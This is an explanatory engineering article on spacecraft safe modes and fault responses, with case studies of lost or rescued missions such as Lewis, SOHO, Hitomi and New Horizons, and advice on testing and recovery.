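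The timing of the fault also helped. A cut-off in the first few minutes would have left BepiColombo in a much looser orbit, with more braking still to do and probably less time to plan it. The cause still matters because many burns lie ahead. As of 2 December, ESA and the manufacturer, Airbus, were still working to understand the fault fully. The two orbiters were due to separate on 9 December, as originally scheduled.

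### Arranging a task so that it can stop

BepiColombo had already survived one interrupted manoeuvre. In April 2024, an electrical fault reduced power to its ion thrusters while they were firing. The team redesigned the route, and the spacecraft reached Mercury 11 months later than planned. Ion thrusters push very gently for months, so engineers have time to notice a problem and work around it, which they don't have during a half-hour braking burn at Jupiter.

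Before launch, planners can allow for interruptions in thrust. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) represents an engine failure by two numbers, its start time and its duration. The spacecraft follows its normal plan until the failure, then coasts. Engineers can use a model like this to test routes against failures at many different times and look for ones from which the spacecraft can still reach its target. The model assumes at most one failure per mission, so it wouldn't show what happens if the engine fails again during the recovery.

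For spacecraft that make brief burns, another approach is to schedule backup burn times. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) studies spacecraft that need regular small burns to hold their orbits. If a fault coincides with a burn, the spacecraft normally has to wait for the next one, even if it recovers much sooner. The paper adds backups between the regular burns. In one of its examples, a fault makes the spacecraft miss its regular burn at the closest point to the Moon and the first two backups, but it recovers in time for the third.

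Extra time and opportunities are not always available. A slow approach can add years to a journey, and spare burns may need propellant that planners would rather keep for science. Cassini and Juno came in too fast for a temporary capture, so their designers had to focus on making sure the burn would finish.

### Deciding phase by phase

The same fault can call for opposite responses at different times. In October 2016, a week before Juno was due to fire its main engine to shorten its orbit, two valves that should have opened in a few seconds took several minutes. JPL's *Mission Prepares for Next Jupiter Pass* reports that the project postponed the burn by at least one orbit to study the problem. Juno could safely wait because it was already in orbit. *Juno Trajectory Redesign Following PRM Cancellation* describes how the team later cancelled the burn and redesigned the mission around the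 existing orbit of about 53 days instead of the planned 14-day orbits. If the valves had stuck in the same way just before the insertion burn in July, Juno would have flown past Jupiter if it had waited.

A designer can compare the two harms directly. Stopping is the better choice if

harm of stopping now < chance that the alarm is real × harm of continuing with that fault.

This example uses invented numbers, with the loss of the mission counted as 100 points of harm. A star tracker alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and continuing with a failed tracker would do 20 points of harm, so the expected harm of continuing is 10. An engine overheating alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being real, and continuing with an overheating engine would destroy the spacecraft, so the expected harm of continuing is 80.

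| Phase | Harm of stopping | Star tracker alarm (10) | Engine alarm (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course correction in cruise | 1 | Stop | Stop |
| Insertion burn, before capture | 95 | Continue | Continue |
| Insertion burn, after capture | 30 | Continue | Stop |

Before capture, the star tracker alarm should not stop the burn even if it is certainly real, because 20 is far less than 95. A better tracker monitor would not change that decision, and the designer can mask the alarm. With the engine alarm, continuing is slightly better than stopping, but both choices will probably lose the mission, so the designer needs a third option, such as a second engine or a slower approach.

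Real estimates will be much rougher than these, but the order of work can be the same:

1. Divide the mission into phases, and split each burn at the point where stopping becomes survivable.
2. For each phase, work out where the spacecraft would end up if it stopped, and how long it would have to wait for help.
3. For each monitor that could stop the task, estimate how often it will be wrong and what the fault would do if the spacecraft carried on.
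4. Choose the response that does less harm. If every choice is bad, change the hardware or the route.
5. Test the abort as thoroughly as the task, and decide in advance when the normal monitors come back on.

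## How safe modes have failed

NEAR's recovery from its aborted burn in 1998 did more harm than the abort. *The NEAR Rendezvous* suggests that the fault protection software, which kept the battery from running flat, may have prolonged the recovery. Six other spacecraft fared worse, and operators regained control of only one, SOHO. Five of the six entered a safe mode that then failed to protect them, often after a false alarm or operator error.

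### Clementine: a thruster that kept firing

Clementine was a small, cheap spacecraft that the US Department of Defense and NASA launched in January 1994 to test lightweight sensors. It mapped the Moon for about ten weeks, and on 3 May its controllers sent it towards the asteroid Geographos. According to NASA, a computer problem at 14:39 UT on 7 May made a thruster fire until the propellant was gone. This left Clementine spinning about 80 times a minute with no way to stop, and it never visited the asteroid.

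If a computer can crash while a thruster is open, something outside the computer has to close the valve. A hardware timer set slightly longer than the longest burn the mission needs is enough. If Clementine had any such protection, it did not work in time.

*Mission Implementation*, a chapter in the National Academies' review of the Clementine mission, describes how the spacecraft became so fragile. The team had 22 months to build it and launched it before writing and testing all of its software. The computer crashed many times in flight, and the operators were exhausted by the time they finished mapping the Moon. The reviewers thought the strain may well have contributed to the loss, and that another six to eight months of preparation would have been more realistic. They were assessing how to run low-cost missions, not investigating the accident, so their account is better evidence about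 the schedule than about the fault.

Engineers test for this failure before launch by starting a simulated thruster firing, freezing the computer, and measuring how long the valve stays open.

### Lewis: an unstable safe mode and an empty control room

TRW, the manufacturer of NASA's Lewis satellite, specified that its safe mode must keep the solar panels in sunlight for at least 72 hours without help. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) concluded that the satellite was lost because the safe mode's design was flawed and the operators relied on it with too little monitoring.

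The flaw comes from a property of spinning objects. A rigid body has three perpendicular axes about which it can spin without wobbling, and each has its own moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to change the spin. Spin is stable about the axes with the largest and smallest moments but unstable about the intermediate one, which is why a phone tossed end over end also flips sideways.

Call the three moments A, B and C, from smallest to largest. If the body spins about the intermediate axis at rate Ω, a small wobble grows in proportion to e^(kt), where t is time and

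k = Ω √[(C − B)(B − A) / (A × C)].

B lies between A and C, so both brackets are positive and the wobble grows. For a spin about either of the other axes, the corresponding product is negative, so the wobble oscillates without growing.

In an invented example, a spacecraft has moments of inertia of 80, 100 and 120 kilogram-metres squared and spins at two revolutions a minute, or 0.209 radians a second. Here k is about 0.043 per second and the wobble grows tenfold every 54 seconds, so a tilt of a tenth of a degree becomes 10 degrees in less than two minutes.

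Lewis's safe mode pointed the satellite's intermediate axis at the Sun and relied on a single gyroscope that measured rotation only about the other two axes. The satellite could therefore start to spin about this unstable axis without detecting it.

Lewis reached a temporary orbit 300 kilometres up on 23 August 1997. At first contact it was already running on its backup processor, for reasons nobody could establish, and its data recorder would not play back. On the morning of 25 August the operators switched it to the main processor. They failed to make contact at the next opportunity, and when they regained contact, Lewis was out of control and its battery was 43 per cent discharged. They put it into safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours, and left to rest.

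TRW had only one crew, to save money, and the ground stations were unavailable for seven hours a day. The board counted 12 hours in which nobody was watching. During that time, as the board reconstructed it:

1. A slight imbalance between the thrusters started a spin about the Sun-pointing axis.
2. The spin spread into the axes that the gyroscope could measure, and the thrusters fired again and again to correct it.
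3. A protective rule disabled any set of thrusters that fired for more than 225 milliseconds about one axis within 61.4 seconds. It shut off the first set, the satellite changed processors, and the rule then shut off the second set.
4. With no control left, the spin moved to the axis with the largest moment of inertia. The direction of the angular momentum stays fixed in space, so the satellite itself turned by up to 90 degrees, which left its solar panels almost edge-on to the Sun.

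The rule in step 3 was meant to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin-up from runaway thruster firing, like the one that ended Clementine's mission. But turning off the thrusters is safe only if the satellite is stable without them.

When the operators found the problem, the battery was 72 per cent discharged, and by the next contact that had risen to 82 per cent. They sent commands for three one-second thruster pulses to slow the spin. Contacts lasted about five minutes, and under the time pressure they addressed the second and third commands incorrectly, so only the first ran. They never heard from Lewis again, and it fell into the atmosphere on 28 September.

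TRW had tested the safe mode, but not under the conditions in which it failed. Its engineers adapted a simulation from TOMS, an earlier satellite that pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. They ran it for about twice the required 72 hours, but they assumed perfectly balanced thrusters, no initial spin about the unstable axis, and a higher orbit, with weaker drag, that Lewis had not yet reached. A test with real hardware lasted 100 minutes, about 2 per cent of the time the mode was meant to last. After the loss, engineers added a thruster imbalance to the simulation, and the simulated satellite spun up and lost control much as Lewis had.

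A review by engineers from a commercial spacecraft with a very similar design would probably have found the flaw even sooner. They had already worked out that thruster imbalance made their spacecraft unstable, and used more than one gyroscope in safe mode. NASA's *Monitoring of On-orbit Spacecraft Health and Performance During Early Mission Checkout* (1998) attributes the gaps in monitoring Lewis to "a false belief" that its untested safe mode was stable.

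### SOHO: a safe mode that the operators had changed

SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, launched in December 1995. It operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, a distance radio signals cross in only five seconds. In June 1998, its operators lost it even though they were in contact and sending commands throughout the emergency.

SOHO's safe mode was well designed. Hard-wired electronics fired the thrusters to keep the spacecraft facing the Sun, without using the main attitude control computer. Three gyroscopes measured roll, the rotation about the line to the Sun. The safe-mode electronics needed Gyro A, Gyro B triggered an alarm if SOHO rolled too fast, and the computer used Gyro C when it controlled the thrusters.

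Gyroscopes wear out, so in February 1997 the operations team changed a command sequence so that it could turn off Gyro A after calibration. This was acceptable as long as the sequence also enabled a function that would spin the gyro up again if safe mode began, but the person who made the change left that command out. The joint NASA/ESA board's report (1998) attributes the omission to insufficient knowledge of the system. Nobody outside the operations team was told about the change, and the sequence kept its old name, so anyone who reviewed a schedule by sequence name would have missed it.

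The new option first ran on 24 June 1998. SOHO had entered safe mode four times before, according to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), but never with Gyro A turned off in this way. The earlier recoveries had given the operators confidence in safe mode, but it no longer worked the same way.

That evening a second faulty sequence left Gyro B at the wrong sensitivity, so it showed 20 times the true roll rate. At 7:16 p.m. US Eastern time, SOHO entered safe mode. The team found and corrected the error in Gyro B, but did not notice that Gyro A was switched off. At about 10:20 p.m. they moved SOHO to the next stage of recovery, in which the computer controls the thrusters using Gyro A.

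A gyroscope that is not spinning reads zero. The computer corrected this reading for Gyro A's usual drift, about 2.83 millionths of a radian a second, and so calculated that SOHO was slowly rolling. After some 14 minutes the imaginary error had grown to

0.00000283 radians a second × 860 seconds ≈ 0.0024 radians, or 0.14 degrees,

and the thrusters fired to remove it. The gyro still read zero, so the firing appeared to have no effect, and it continued. In less than a minute SOHO was rolling fast enough for Gyro B to trigger safe mode again.

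The team now had one gyroscope showing no roll and another, Gyro B, showing a lot. They decided that Gyro B was broken and turned it off, but its reading was correct. When they repeated the recovery, the thrusters spun SOHO up again, this time with no alarm for excessive roll. Safe mode began for the third time at 12:38 a.m., after the spacecraft had tilted more than 5 degrees from the Sun, but without Gyro A it could not steady SOHO. Telemetry stopped five minutes later.

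The board found that nothing on the spacecraft had failed. The operators had more than five hours in which they could have prevented the loss by checking whether Gyro A was spinning, a step included in their own script. SOHO also stored its last three sets of readings before each safe mode entry. These would have shown the problem, but the control room in use could not display them conveniently, a shortcoming reported in 1994.

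SOHO's safe mode was designed to last at least 48 hours, so the team had plenty of time to investigate. Yet they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes, because they were trying to get back to a crowded schedule of calibrations and manoeuvres. In March, a similarly hasty recovery had put SOHO straight back into safe mode but caused no lasting damage, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

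The operations team had checked the altered sequence on a simulator, but presumably had not triggered safe mode afterwards. Triggering it would have exposed the missing command if the simulator was accurate enough, though it lacked some of the changes to SOHO's onboard software. Reading the commands line by line with someone who knew the spacecraft should also have revealed the omission. One of SOHO's engineers had already warned the team, in an e-mail about two related sequences, that they must re-enable the function every time they turned off Gyro A.

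Radar located SOHO in July, and the spacecraft's signal returned in August. Engineers thawed its propellant, then pointed it at the Sun again in September.

### Mars Global Surveyor: a safe attitude that overheated a battery

A chain of errors that began with a trivial correction ended Mars Global Surveyor's mission after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the review board's preliminary report, traces the chain.

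The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005 operators updated the direction in which the high-gain antenna should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's safe mode. They entered the number with slightly different precision in the two systems. The difference had no practical effect, but it showed up in a later readout of the memory. In June 2006 the team tried to correct it but sent the correction to the wrong memory address. This overwrote the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and the antenna direction for contingency mode.

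Nothing happened for five months. Then, on 2 November, a routine command to move the arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection software flagged the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode. The spacecraft's new attitude exposed one of its two batteries directly to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software, which treated a hot battery as an overcharged one, stopped charging it. The other battery could not support the whole load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

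Controllers had a 13-minute contact just after the fault. They saw many alarms and called in specialists, but the telemetry showed the array moving freely on its backup controller and no sign of immediate danger. About two hours later the main receivers picked up no signal, because the second overwritten setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Other equipment had recorded a faint signal from the spacecraft within hours of the fault, but the team did not learn of it until the following week.

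The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were not good enough to catch the error. It also criticised the design, because the spacecraft had reacted to a supposedly stuck array by adopting an attitude thermally unsafe for a battery. A thermal simulation of contingency mode, run for several orbits with the arrays and the Sun in different positions, should have revealed this weakness, which was unrelated to the bad upload. The upload needed a simpler check that compared the memory before and after to confirm that only the intended values had changed.

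### Hitomi: false data, then reversed thrusters

JAXA launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure from partial telemetry and simulations. Dates and times are in Japan Standard Time.

**How a false rotation reading made Hitomi spin.** Hitomi tracked its attitude with gyroscopes, which respond quickly but drift, and a star tracker, which corrected the drift. Software called a Kalman filter combined the two, weighting each by its estimated reliability. After Hitomi turned to a new target at about 3:22 a.m., the filter restarted. The designers had set it to respond strongly at first so that observations could begin sooner. Its estimate of the gyroscopes' drift would therefore jump, then settle as star tracker readings arrived.

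This time the tracker dropped out at about 4:10, just after the jump, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. Hitomi was not rotating, but its software calculated that it was and used the reaction wheels to cancel the motion. That made the satellite rotate for real. The tracker was working again by about 4:14. At 21.7 degrees an hour, however, the true attitude and the calculated one differ by 1 degree after

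60 minutes ÷ 21.7 = 2.8 minutes,

and the software rejected any tracker reading that was more than 1 degree from its own calculation. It threw away the correct measurements for the rest of the morning.

Hitomi had Sun sensors that could have exposed the mistake. The designers did not use them for this check because the sensors were accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could take the satellite 30 degrees from the Sun, and the project wanted to avoid unnecessary safe modes. The software instead calculated the angle to the Sun from its own attitude estimate, which was wrong. JAXA had also considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker whose readings were not getting through, but it left that job to the ground team without explaining it properly.

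Telemetry showed abnormal attitude and temperatures during three contacts, at 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52, and low power during two of them. Ground controllers did not intervene. Meanwhile, momentum kept building up in the wheels because the magnetic devices that normally removed it depended on the same faulty attitude estimate. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120.

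Shortly after 10:00, the wheels reached their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This could have saved the spacecraft, because the mode switched to backup equipment and found the Sun with a Sun sensor, so the false estimate no longer mattered. But the table that converted a desired turn into thruster firings contained wrong signs, and Hitomi broke up.

JAXA gives a simplified example, in which the satellite needs a push of 100 units in the negative direction about one axis:

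| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firing times from the faulty table | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After a fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest value from all four | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct firing times for a push the opposite way | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A thruster cannot fire for a negative time, but the fuel-saving step turned the negative times into plausible ones for the opposite command. Positive pushes still worked, so when the satellite was turning in the positive direction, each attempt to slow it down made it spin faster. In normal safe mode, Hitomi would have turned at a quarter of a degree a second. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would snap off at about 150 degrees a second, and that the extendable structure carrying one of the instruments would fail at 90 to 125. Hitomi broke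 up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after entering safe mode.

The wrong thruster settings had been on board Hitomi for 27 days. Extending the satellite's optical bench in orbit changed how its mass was distributed, so on 25 February an operator at a support company calculated new settings. The operator had to remove minus signs from the output of one software tool before entering the numbers into the next. The operator had used both tools but had never done this job, and there was no manual. A colleague was asked aloud to simulate the result but did not realise that the new settings needed checking. JAXA did not confirm that anyone had checked them, and an operator sent them to Hitomi on 28 February.

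One simulated safe mode entry with the new thruster table would have shown the satellite spinning up. JAXA's remedies include testing new settings on a simulator if nobody verified them before launch, and using independent measurements, such as Sun sensor readings or solar panel power, to detect a wrong attitude. The second remedy would probably have put Hitomi into safe mode earlier. With the same thruster table, that might only have made the satellite break up sooner, although JAXA's analysis suggests that an earlier response could have used the wheels instead of the thrusters.

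### Lunar Trailblazer: restarts that restored the fault

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA orbiter meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost its signal the next day. Nearly all the direct causes listed in NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) are flaws in how the spacecraft responded to faults.

An overvoltage monitor had too low a limit, so it tripped four times although the voltage was fine. Safe mode then used a stored value with the wrong sign and turned the solar arrays away from the Sun. The overvoltage response should have stopped the safe mode sequence before moving the arrays itself, but a bug kept both running. Their commands collided and the computer rebooted. Communication errors between the computer and the power system set off another response, which reset the power.

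The operators found the pointing error and turned the arrays round, but they did not correct the value in permanent memory, so the next reset pointed the arrays away from the Sun again. Spirit's fault also survived its resets, because it was in flash memory. The resets also restarted the radio in the wrong configuration. For about four hours the team could see the spacecraft's carrier signal and had the corrections ready to send, but the radio could not accept commands. The radio came up correctly on its third restart, but the battery gave out within five minutes.

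The board thought that the team could have recovered from any one of these problems with enough time. Several could have been fixed before launch. A power specialist had worked out the correct overvoltage limit, but it never got into the software. A test of the array motors had shown the two arrays turning in opposite directions, and engineers closed the issue with a note that the flight software would allow for it. A complete test, from the final software to the moving arrays, would have shown whether it did. This test was on the project's list of tests that should not be skipped, but nobody completed it. Just before shipping, the team loaded a new safe mode configuration and ran a shortened test in which the arrays could not move.

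Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, told Michigan Public (2026) that it was improving fault management, flight software and pre-launch testing.

### Why the fallbacks failed

The flaws had usually existed for some time before the spacecraft needed safe mode. This excludes Clementine, because the published accounts barely describe its fallback.

| Mission | Flaw | When it arose | When safe mode exposed it |
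|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Unstable axis towards the Sun, with no measurement of spin about it | Design | Third or fourth day in orbit |
| SOHO | No command to restart a gyroscope | February 1997 | June 1998 |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Antenna direction overwritten | June 2006 | November 2006 |
| Hitomi | Wrong signs in the thruster table | February 2016 | March 2016 |
| Lunar Trailblazer | Wrong sign in the array position | Before launch | First day or so in flight |

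Ordinary operations could not reveal most of these errors. If an operator uploads a bad setting for the main camera, the next pictures will be wrong and someone will notice. A bad setting that only safe mode uses has no effect until safe mode begins, when the spacecraft may have a few hours of power left. Rarely used code is risky for this reason, even if programmers wrote it as carefully as the rest.

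Sensible maintenance introduced three of the five flaws after launch. One change was meant to reduce wear on a gyroscope, another to correct a mismatch, and the third to account for a change in the satellite's shape. The people involved could hardly have avoided all changes, but they were wrong to treat changes to the fallback as routine because the spacecraft was not using it at the time.

Safe modes have also failed because they shared data, commands or assumptions with the systems they were supposed to back up. Hitomi checked its attitude estimate against a Sun angle derived from that same estimate. On Mars Global Surveyor, a single upload caused the false alarm and misdirected the antenna that controllers needed to deal with it. Similarly, one upload disabled both Viking Lander 1's normal link and its backup. Lunar Trailblazer's engineers calculated its launch settings from the same wrong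 definition of the array axes, so comparing the numbers with each other would not have revealed the error.

Neither Lewis's operators nor SOHO's had established what state their spacecraft was in before deciding how quickly to act. Lewis's operators went to bed because they thought they had 72 hours, while SOHO's rushed even though they had at least 48. The sensible order is to confirm quickly that safe mode is working, by checking power, temperatures, rotation and the sensors it depends on, and to slow down only after that. For Lewis, this would have meant keeping watch overnight, since four good hours were weak evidence that the next 68 would be safe.

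This section covers only failures, so it does not show how often safe modes work. Most safe-mode entries leave the team tired and lose a few days of science, but do not lead to a formal investigation.

### How to test a safe mode

A reviewer should begin by injecting faults, which means making a simulated or real component fail and letting the spacecraft respond on its own. Dead components are easier to handle than plausible but wrong readings, which contributed to the failures of both SOHO and Hitomi. The injected faults should therefore include a sensor stuck at zero, a slow drift and a reading with the wrong sign. Some should affect the equipment that safe mode itself uses. The tests should also include false alarms, because a healthy spacecraft should survive its own fault responses, and Lunar Trailblazer didn't. An injected fault should stay in place after a reset, or the test will make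 resets look more useful than they are.

The spacecraft has to be able to enter safe mode from every operating mode, including safe mode itself, because each mode leaves the equipment in a different condition. SOHO could enter safe mode without trouble from normal observations, but not after the altered gyro calibration. On Lunar Trailblazer, a second response was triggered while the first was still running. A reviewer can trigger the same overlap to check whether the two sets of commands conflict.

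The number of tests grows quickly. Suppose that a spacecraft has 8 operating modes, 25 faults worth testing and 2 sets of redundant hardware. (These numbers are invented.) One test of each combination makes

8 × 25 × 2 = 400 tests.

Testing all 400 combinations for two hours each would take 800 hours, or about 33 days of continuous running. If every test lasted the full 72 hours that Lewis's safe mode was supposed to last, they would take 28,800 hours, more than three years. Testing every pair of faults would multiply the total by 12. It is more practical to test every combination briefly, then test the most worrying ones for longer, using a simulator that runs faster than real time.

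Tests need long stays in safe mode because some failures build up slowly. Suppose another invented spacecraft has 480 watt-hours of usable energy in its battery and loses a net 80 watt-hours on each two-hour orbit in safe mode. After one orbit the battery is still 83 per cent full, so the spacecraft would pass a short test. After six orbits, or 12 hours, the battery is empty. A long simulation can also mislead, as Lewis's did, if it leaves out small disturbances that accumulate. The reviewer should ask for a simulation that includes unequal thrusters, some initial spin, an aged battery, and the spacecraft's actual orbit.

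Sign errors need a physical test, because a program can be internally consistent and still turn the hardware the wrong way. Engineers can run the final flight software, shine a lamp on a Sun sensor and watch which way the solar arrays move. For thrusters, they should command turns in both directions about all three axes. With Hitomi's faulty table, only the three negative turns would have failed, so a check in one direction could have missed the error.

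These tests apply only to the spacecraft as it was on the day of the test. After launch, the team needs a list of every setting and command sequence that safe mode depends on, and should simulate another safe mode entry whenever one of them changes. NASA and ESA recommended revalidating the whole operations script whenever any part of it changes. The simulator must have the same software and settings as the spacecraft, and the team should compare the spacecraft's memory with the intended contents after each upload. A deliberate safe mode entry in flight, like XMM-Newton's tests in 2025, gives stronger evidence, but it is itself risky and makes sense only after the simulations have gone well.

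Operators need testing too. Lewis's launch rehearsals did not reveal that one crew was not enough, and Lunar Trailblazer's were not detailed enough to prepare its team for several faults at once. A good rehearsal would use the people on the rota, give them only the data the spacecraft sends in safe mode, and start at an inconvenient time. Lunar Trailblazer's signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, and the on-call specialists joined online between about 6:00 and 8:00.

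## Recovering from safe mode and returning to normal work

A spacecraft can enter safe mode within minutes, but people usually need days to get it out. They spend most of that time waiting for signals, working out what happened and checking commands before sending them.

### The order of a recovery

Procedures vary between missions, but the steps generally come in this order:

1. Notice that the signal is missing, weaker than expected or different in form, and check the ground station first. Alice Bowman, who ran operations for New Horizons, says in Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost* that the ground station causes nine out of ten signal losses.
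2. Get telemetry at whatever low rate safe mode provides. When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, it stopped sending science data and returned only data on its own health, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*.
3. Confirm that the spacecraft is generating enough power, staying at a safe temperature and holding steady. If the battery is draining, fix that before investigating anything else.
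4. Find the cause. Engineers compare the last readings before the fault with the commands then running, and try to reproduce the fault on a simulator.
5. Clear the fault or work around it. The correction must also go into permanent memory, or the next restart may undo it, as on Lunar Trailblazer.
6. Turn equipment back on one unit at a time and check the telemetry after each. If two units come on together and the voltage drops, nobody can tell which one is to blame.
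7. Resume normal work with commands that fit the current time, because the old sequence assumed that the spacecraft had never stopped.

A step that depends on the result of the previous one adds at least one round-trip signal time to the recovery. How hard the team tries to save time depends on what it would otherwise miss. In 2010, JPL did not expect Cassini to be fully working again before a flyby of Titan nine days after the fault, but the spacecraft had 53 more Titan flybys planned. New Horizons, by contrast, would fly past Pluto only once.

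### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015 New Horizons was ten days from its closest approach to Pluto, travelling towards it at about 1.2 million kilometres a day with no means of stopping. That morning the team sent its main computer the core sequence, the nine days of commands that would run the flyby. The computer had to write these commands to its flash memory while compressing earlier images to make room for new ones, and it could not keep up with both.

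*New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) reports that the fault protection software then stopped detecting the main computer's heartbeat and put the backup in charge. New Horizons entered safe mode, spinning five times a minute and pointing at Earth, with no command sequence running. NASA found a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands, but no hardware or software fault.

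| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 4:21 a.m. | The team begins sending the core sequence to the main computer |
| 1:10 p.m. | Telemetry shows the commands arriving |
| 1:54 p.m. | The signal stops |
| 3:11 p.m. | The signal returns, now from the backup computer |
| 4:00 p.m. | A review board meets |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The board's stakeholders approve a recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 a.m. | The first recovery commands leave Earth |
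| 4:00 p.m. | The board reviews progress and finds the main computer healthy |
| 6 July, 2:43 a.m. | The main computer is back in charge |
| About 9:30 a.m. | The team confirms that New Horizons has stopped spinning and has cleared recorder space for the flyby |
| 7 July | The core sequence starts on schedule |

A signal took 8 hours 49 minutes to reach New Horizons and return. Bowman's team found time for four such exchanges before the core sequence had to start, and planned to use three and keep one in reserve. Four exchanges take more than 35 hours, over half the time that remained when the plan was approved. In Nautilus' account, an excerpt from a book by mission leader Alan Stern and David Grinspoon, the team had time for only three exchanges and finished with four hours to spare. Bowman's detailed timeline suggests a larger margin, though the two accounts may differ in how they count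 the final reloading of files.

The first set of commands restored normal communications, increasing the data rate about 100-fold. The second returned control to the main computer, something the team had never done in flight. The third prepared the spacecraft for the flyby. The team also had to reload supporting files, some of which it had first sent in December.

The engineers switched back to the main computer even though the backup was working and already had a copy of the core sequence in its flash memory. They had written the flyby commands to run with the main computer in charge, and they had much more experience operating the spacecraft that way. The earlier switch to the backup had also reversed the polarity of the radio signal needed for sending commands. Switching back was a new risk, but it let them fly the sequence they had rehearsed, and they could first test the procedure on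 two full simulators. Nautilus reports that with only one simulator the recovery would have taken days longer.

Stern simplified the job by giving up every observation planned before 7 July. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) puts the loss at 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, or about 6 per cent. Later observations from closer range made up for almost all of them. The exception was a final search for small moons, which would have been several times more sensitive than the previous one. The team also restarted the interrupted image compression. According to Nautilus, this saved all 63 images, but Bowman reports that part of one data set was lost.

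Years earlier, the team had estimated that an unfamiliar fault would take about four days to fix at Pluto's distance. Most of the highest-priority observations began three days before closest approach, so the team set the core sequence to start seven days before. New Horizons lost 2 days, 22 hours and 38 minutes of normal activity. The fault came three days before the core sequence was due to start, so even a four-day recovery would have left time for the most important science.

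### Who may end safe mode

A spacecraft needs only a sign that something is wrong to enter safe mode, but leaving safely requires some reason to think that the problem has gone or no longer matters, which is harder for it to establish. The computer making the decision may be faulty, and a unit that works after a reset may fail again an hour later. People on the ground can consult design documents, test a theory on a simulator and notice a mistake in last week's upload.

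Waiting is also usually less harmful than leaving safe mode too soon. A healthy spacecraft that stays in safe mode for an extra day loses a day of work. If it leaves with the fault still present, it may damage itself or fail the same way again, with a little less propellant or battery charge each time. Human approval doesn't prevent bad decisions, however, as SOHO's hurried recoveries in 1998 showed.

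Automatic exit makes sense when people cannot respond before an opportunity passes. The 22 hours around New Horizons' closest approach contained the mission's most valuable observations. A recovery like the one on 4 July would have taken longer, because its three exchanges with Earth would have required 26 hours 27 minutes even if the engineers had needed no time to think.

The spacecraft therefore had an encounter mode for the flyby, in which it would respond to a fault and then resume the sequence by itself. A restart took about seven minutes, according to Lakdawalla's notes from a NASA briefing. The planners repeated each of the highest-priority observations, leaving at least seven minutes between attempts so that a single reset could not ruin both. Bowman adds that they stored the two versions on different recorders.

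Returning automatically to a sequence is much easier than diagnosing an unknown fault. The spacecraft didn't need to work out what to do next, because engineers had written and tested the remaining commands, and the clock showed where to rejoin them. *The New Horizons Spacecraft: Past Performance, Future Potential* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the command to leave encounter mode failed, a timer would end the mode and put the spacecraft into safe mode. If the spacecraft entered safe mode just before the flyby, operators could use a single procedure to put it into encounter mode and move it to the right point in the sequence.

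Parker Solar Probe has a different reason to leave its temporary safe state without permission, because it cannot stay in that state for long near the Sun. In both cases, the designers knew in advance what the spacecraft should return to. A designer considering automatic exit should also limit the number of attempts, so that a spacecraft with a recurring fault eventually waits for help.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

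Imken and colleagues at JPL compiled a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. It is the best available basis for estimating how often safe mode interrupts a mission. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019), Pujari, Imken and Lightsey used it to model the time between events and the time needed to recover.

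The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown, but the boundaries can be blurry. NASA's explanation would place New Horizons' 2015 computer overload under operations, because the commands had the computer do two demanding jobs at once, although the overload looks like a computer fault.

The model uses a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often fit to failure data:

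P(event by time t) = 1 − exp(−(t / scale)^shape).

The scale is the time by which about 63 per cent of events have happened. The shape describes how the rate changes over time. If the shape is 1, the event is equally likely on any day. If it is below 1, the event becomes less likely the longer it has not happened, and if it is above 1, the event becomes more likely.

| What the curve describes | Shape | Scale | Average |
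|---|---|---|---|
| Time between safe-mode events | 0.867 | 227.9 days | 245 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59.0 hours | 56 hours |

For a 200-day flight, the chance of at least one safe-mode event is

1 − exp(−(200 / 227.9)^0.867) = 1 − exp(−0.893) ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent.

This agrees with the 60 per cent in Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a secondary account of the same research.

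The recovery curve implies that about 30 per cent of recoveries finish within a day, 71 per cent within three days and 96 per cent within a week. Pujari and colleagues found that a combination of two curves fits the recovery times better, with about 5 per cent of recoveries clustering around nine days and the rest averaging about two. A planner who allows only for the average recovery will have far too little time in those few longer cases.

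The 56 hours also leave out part of the interruption. In their mission simulations, Pujari and colleagues add the wait until a contact pass reveals the problem, with passes three days apart, and 12 hours to restore normal operations afterwards. If the wait averages half the gap between passes, a typical outage lasts

36 + 56 + 12 = 104 hours, or about 4.3 days.

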